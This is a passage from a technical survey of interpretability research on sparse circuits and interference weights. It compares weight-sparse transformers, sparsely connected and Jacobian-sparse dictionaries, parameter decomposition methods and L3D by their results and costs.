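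A better dictionary might help because some of the transcoder's features have several meanings, and each meaning needs its own connections. Such features can't account for all the helpful weights, because only about 122 million virtual weights begin or end at a transcoder feature. Even if all of those were helpful, another 36 million helpful weights would connect only tokens, positions and logits, or determine attention between tokens. The four attention heads may also have mixed roles, and splitting them into simpler parts could change those weights.

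Shabalin and Piotrowski give an example of how the choice of dictionary affects a circuit. On a prompt that a model completes with "red", one transcoder's circuit contained only features that closely matched single neurons. Another transcoder had features that responded mainly to the token "red", and the writing directions of two of these were close to combinations of four neurons. They call the evidence weak. The two features were active together, so the dictionary may have split one concept in two.

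The score may matter more than Turner and colleagues suggest. The individual effects of the harmful weights, scaled up from the sample, total about 0.5 nats, several times the increase in loss from filtering to 15% density. A method that removed harmful weights but kept equally effective helpful ones might therefore do much better than the pruning curve. The learned mask in Arora and colleagues' toy model lowered the loss by removing weights. The gain in a transformer could be much smaller than the total suggests, because random error inflates the total and the effects of separate ablations may not add up.

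Arora and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B also suggest that the method used to rank components can matter more than whether the components are neurons or sparse autoencoder features. They measured how well small sets of components preserved the model's answers on specific tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For addition, neurons scored 0.27 when ranked by a single gradient and 0.51 when ranked by gradients averaged along a path. Sparse autoencoder features scored 0.24 and 0.46. These methods ranked whole neurons and features rather than individual weights, and a narrow task like addition may need far fewer components than predicting ordinary text.

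## Training for sparse connections and decomposing parameters

Filtering takes the trained model and its units as given. If the filtered model is still dense because of the choice of units, researchers can try to change the units or the model. Some train a new transformer with few connections from the start. Others train dictionaries for sparse connections or look for better units in the weight matrices.

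### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 to predict Python code, with nearly every weight set to zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell during training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This rule limits the number of connections directly, so the loss contains no penalty for them.

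In such a model, researchers can use neurons and the individual dimensions of the residual stream, called channels, as the units of description. Each connection between a neuron and a channel is then a parameter that training can adjust separately. Neurons also interact with far fewer other neurons than in a dense model. If the stream has 2,000 channels and each neuron reads from two and writes to two, the chance that one neuron writes to a channel that another reads is about 2 × 2 / 2,000, or 0.2%. In a dense model, nearly every such pair has a nonzero virtual weight.

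Gao argues in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that training for sparse connections is a straightforward way to be sure a model has no interference weights. The argument is based on the design, not on measurements, and the 2025 paper leaves interference weights for future study.

The argument is also weaker for products of parameters. For example, if "IN" and "contrib" both write to a channel that promotes "utions", "IN" still promotes "utions". Sparse training makes such sharing rarer but doesn't rule it out. Gao and colleagues found that their models often still spread a concept over several units that also have other functions, although much less than dense models do. The researchers suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to a model.

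The readability test used 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a mask over the model's units was trained to minimise both the task loss and the number of units kept. The pruned model replaces each discarded unit's activation with its average over the training data. At the same task loss, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted code equally well overall.

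One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark the model predicts.

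A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from this account. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average so that the model uses only one. Both errors occurred, and the second also occurred in the unpruned model.

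These successes depend on choosing a task first. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit without task data. They are less optimistic about the bracket circuit, whose six main channels have 283 connections. Components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The connections a task does not use could serve other tasks or no purpose, and finding out requires a test across the full training data. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, tries to interpret single weights across all of that data with an automated pipeline built on a language model.

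Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a given total size, increasing sparsity shrinks a model's circuits but worsens its predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the most capable ones.

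Training a new sparse model also doesn't explain an existing dense one, so Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the sparse model's activations and those of a dense model at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a smaller effect. These preliminary results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information in corresponding places.

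### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits for choosing a pronoun to match a name and for choosing a pronoun that refers to the first of two people. On a third task, telling questions from statements, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models had none. The circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that they did not match what the complete models were doing.

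- Pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model has to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten units for a similar loss on the real pronoun task.
- In the complete model, one attention head looked mainly at the name. In the pruned model, the same head spread its attention evenly over all tokens and worked only because the remaining units were nearly silent everywhere except on names.
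- Some units changed their meaning. One was positive on male names in the complete model and negative on female names in the pruned one.
- Circuits could fail on inputs slightly different from those used for pruning. Drori pruned one model on sentences about two people of opposite genders, where a circuit can succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

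Normalisation explains part of the problem. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 before the final layer's normalisation, and one unit contributes 0.5 in the direction of the correct answer. Rescaling the stream to length 1 reduces that contribution to 0.05. If pruning has already shrunk the stream to length 1, the contribution stays at 0.5, so a unit that had little effect in the complete model can decide the answer by itself. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation can't be the only cause.

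In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggests another cause. In a large network, pruning can remove units whose effects cancel in just the way needed for the right answer. The researcher proposes testing a circuit against an adversary that restores whichever discarded units raise the loss most. A faithful circuit should pass this test, because units that don't matter should be harmless whether they are present or absent.

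Drori criticizes the pruning method, and the results reveal little about sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit correctly predicted errors in a complete model, so pruning does not always mislead. Drori also set discarded units to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. However, the problem extends to interference weights, because a mask learned over virtual weights, like the one that lowered the loss in the toy model, is also optimized to find the combination that performs best. It could keep a set of connections that predicts text well through a mechanism the original model doesn't use.

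### Dictionaries with few connections

Drori's sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders leave the language model alone and train its dictionaries. Each layer has a cross-layer transcoder for the MLP and a sparse autoencoder for the attention output. In the sparse version of the network, a feature t no longer reads the model's activations. Its input, leaving out biases, is

Σ m(s → t) × w(s → t) × aₛ

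where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, w is the virtual weight and m is a learned mask value of 0 or 1. The same connections apply to every text. The first layer's input is an exception because every feature can read it directly.

Training also includes an ordinary run of the dictionaries on the real activations. The loss penalises reconstruction errors in both runs, differences between the two, and the number of connections kept. Without the ordinary run, the dictionaries could learn to reproduce the model's activations by unrelated means, and errors in early layers would disrupt the training of later ones.

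Unlike scores based on co-activation, this design can distinguish unused weights from weights that successfully inhibit their targets. The penalty removes an unused weight because its removal changes nothing. Removing an inhibiting weight switches the target on by mistake and increases the reconstruction error, so training favors keeping it.

The method can keep harmful connections because it trains the mask to reproduce the model's own activations, including any errors that interference causes in them. If an interference weight changes a later feature on real text, the mask has to keep that weight to reproduce the change accurately. The method therefore favours connections that affect the activations, whether or not they help to predict the next token.

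The results come from Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model. Allowing more connections reduced the reconstruction error, but the error stayed high even when the mask kept every connection, because errors accumulate from layer to layer. Many features were never active, a problem that also affected ordinary dictionaries trained the same way.

With a median of about 100 connections per feature, many connections made sense. For example, a feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 inputs. Most of them, including the strongest, came from features for "of" in different contexts, because the dictionary had split one useful signal into many. Other connections still made no sense. A feature for the token after "y" received a strong input from one for the token after words such as "digital" and "visual". Drori didn't compare these connections with the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries,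 and doubted that they gave much more insight.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model of Boolean logic that cross-layer transcoders can also skip intermediate steps. A penalty on the number of connections would not obviously prevent this, since a shortcut may need fewer connections than the computation the model actually performs.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two sparse autoencoders at once, one on the input x of an MLP layer and one on its output y. They measure the connections between the two sets of features with the Jacobian J, whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the change in output feature i for a small change in input feature j. The loss is

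error(x) + error(y) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

where the first two terms are reconstruction errors, k is the number of features each autoencoder keeps active, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian for one token would have about a billion entries. Only the active features matter, so with k = 32 the calculation needs just 1,024. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

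In the Pythia models, the penalty made the Jacobians much sparser, with only slightly worse reconstruction and features about as interpretable as usual. The MLP was also nearly linear when described in these features, so the effect of a small change approximately predicts the effect of a larger one. Farnik and colleagues could not make the Jacobians nearly as sparse in models with random weights. This suggests that language models learn sparse computations during training, which gives some support to the idea of a sparse ideal model.

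The evidence about interference weights is indirect. The penalty covers only features that are active on the same token, so it doesn't penalize connections between features that never occur together. As Drori points out, the strong connections can also differ from token to token, so a sparse Jacobian doesn't provide one short list of inputs that holds for every text.

### Splitting the weights into components

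Parameter decomposition needs no features to begin with. It writes the model's weights as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

and looks for components of which only a few matter on any one input. Shi and colleagues describe three requirements in the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). The components have to sum to the original weights, each should have low rank, and a few should be enough to reproduce the model's output on any input. A component of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction, like the outer products in Olah's formula for compressed weights.

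The earlier network with one intended connection, from French text to accented letters, shows how parameter decomposition could isolate interference. The network's only component stores that connection, but it also adds 0.6 to the input for accented letters on chemistry texts. The decomposition can mark the component as unimportant on chemistry texts only if removing that 0.6 barely changes the output. In that case, the interference is an effect of the component on texts where it isn't important, and no separate connection from chemistry to accented letters needs explaining.

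A component may seem unimportant only because another component cancels its effect, so later methods test removing many combinations of components. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) learns rank-one components and, during training, randomly removes those it estimates to be unimportant. It needs less compute than APD and is less sensitive to its settings. However, each component belongs to a single weight matrix, so researchers have to group components to describe a mechanism that spans several layers. The SPD paper leaves a method for this to future work.

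Its 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the most damaging combinations, much as the comment on Drori's post recommends. Shi and colleagues report that, in a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters, the method split 28 million of them into 38,912 rank-one pieces, of which only about 6,500 to 7,000 were ever in use. That number barely changed when the researchers allowed half as many pieces or four times as many, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew with the size of the dictionary. The pieces may therefore depend less on an arbitrary choice of dictionary size. However, a 320-step search found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically.

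*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* presents a method called L3D, which decomposes gradients instead of weights. For each input, L3D picks another input at random and measures how far apart the model's two outputs are. The gradient of that distance shows which changes to the parameters would move the first output towards or away from the second. L3D then learns a set of directions in parameter space, called subnetworks, so that it can reconstruct the gradient for any pair from only a few of them. The subnetworks don't have to sum to the original weights.

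On a network that stores five features in two dimensions, like the pentagon, L3D found one subnetwork per feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which the paper links to interference when several features are active at once.

The paper's toy model of circuit superposition is a harder test because the circuits share parameters. The model has ten inputs, five hidden dimensions and ten outputs, and it learns to output Ax, where x is the input and A is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. Each hidden dimension carries information about several inputs, so its weights to an output serve several circuits. L3D divided the network into ten subnetworks, each of which mostly connected one input to all the outputs, with an error of 6.4%. Apart from a scaling factor for each subnetwork, the values of A calculated from the subnetworks closely matched the true ones, with an r² of 0.92.

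This is encouraging evidence that a method can recover intended connection strengths from shared parameters. But nearly every entry of A is a real connection, so the experiment can't test whether L3D would assign zero weight to connections that the ideal circuit lacks, which is the difficulty with interference weights. The network's virtual weights would also be a useful baseline, since they should approximate A in a network trained to output Ax.

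L3D is less accurate on real models. With 100 subnetworks, its error was 40% for one attention block of a small language model and 23% for one block of an image classifier. Many of the language model's subnetworks still looked interpretable, such as one that predicts "a" after "Once upon". L3D also relies on gradients, which describe only small changes to the parameters. In a toy model that squares its inputs, changing the weights along one subnetwork mainly affected the matching output, but large changes began to affect the others.

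### Two objections to adding up components

Olah and colleagues doubt that mechanisms combine by addition, and name APD as a method that assumes they do. In their example of two features stored in opposite directions, one weight of 2 doubles both features, so two components that sum to 2 can't each supply the full weight. L3D doesn't require components to sum to the weights, but it still assumes that each gradient is a sum of a few directions.

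The second objection applies even if the components are correct. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that components in different layers still have virtual weights between them, through the residual stream. A model with 7,000 active components has about 24 million pairs, and their directions must share a limited number of dimensions. Large weights can therefore appear between components that never work together, as they do between transcoder features. Researchers would still need measures such as effectiveness and helpfulness to decide which weights to include in a circuit.

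Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition separates circuits from interference in a network where the interference is known in advance. Olah and colleagues' second toy circuit would suit such a test, since only about 1% of its virtual weights correspond to intended connections. A successful decomposition would recover those connections and leave the rest at zero.

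### What each approach gives up

| Approach | What researchers train | Largest demonstration described here | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | A new model | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | The original model, and 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | Dictionaries and a mask for an existing model | Pythia-70m | Faithfulness, because reconstruction errors are large |
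| Jacobian sparse autoencoders | Two dictionaries around one MLP layer | One layer at a time in Pythia-410m | A fixed set of connections for all texts |
| APD, SPD and VPD | Components that sum to the existing weights | A language model with 67 million parameters | Scale, and some adversarial tests still fail |
| L3D | Directions in parameter space | One block of a small language model | Accuracy, with a 40% error on that block |

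Gao and colleagues' sparsity figures are not directly comparable with the density of Turner and colleagues' filtered model. Gao and colleagues count nonzero parameters in a model trained to be sparse, while the density is the share of virtual weights that the filter keeps, and there are a hundred virtual weights for every original parameter. A fairer comparison would compute the weight-sparse model's virtual weights in the same way and ablate them one at a time. If sparse training prevents interference, few of the nonzero virtual weights should be harmful, and none of the large ones should resemble the connection from "IN" to "utions".
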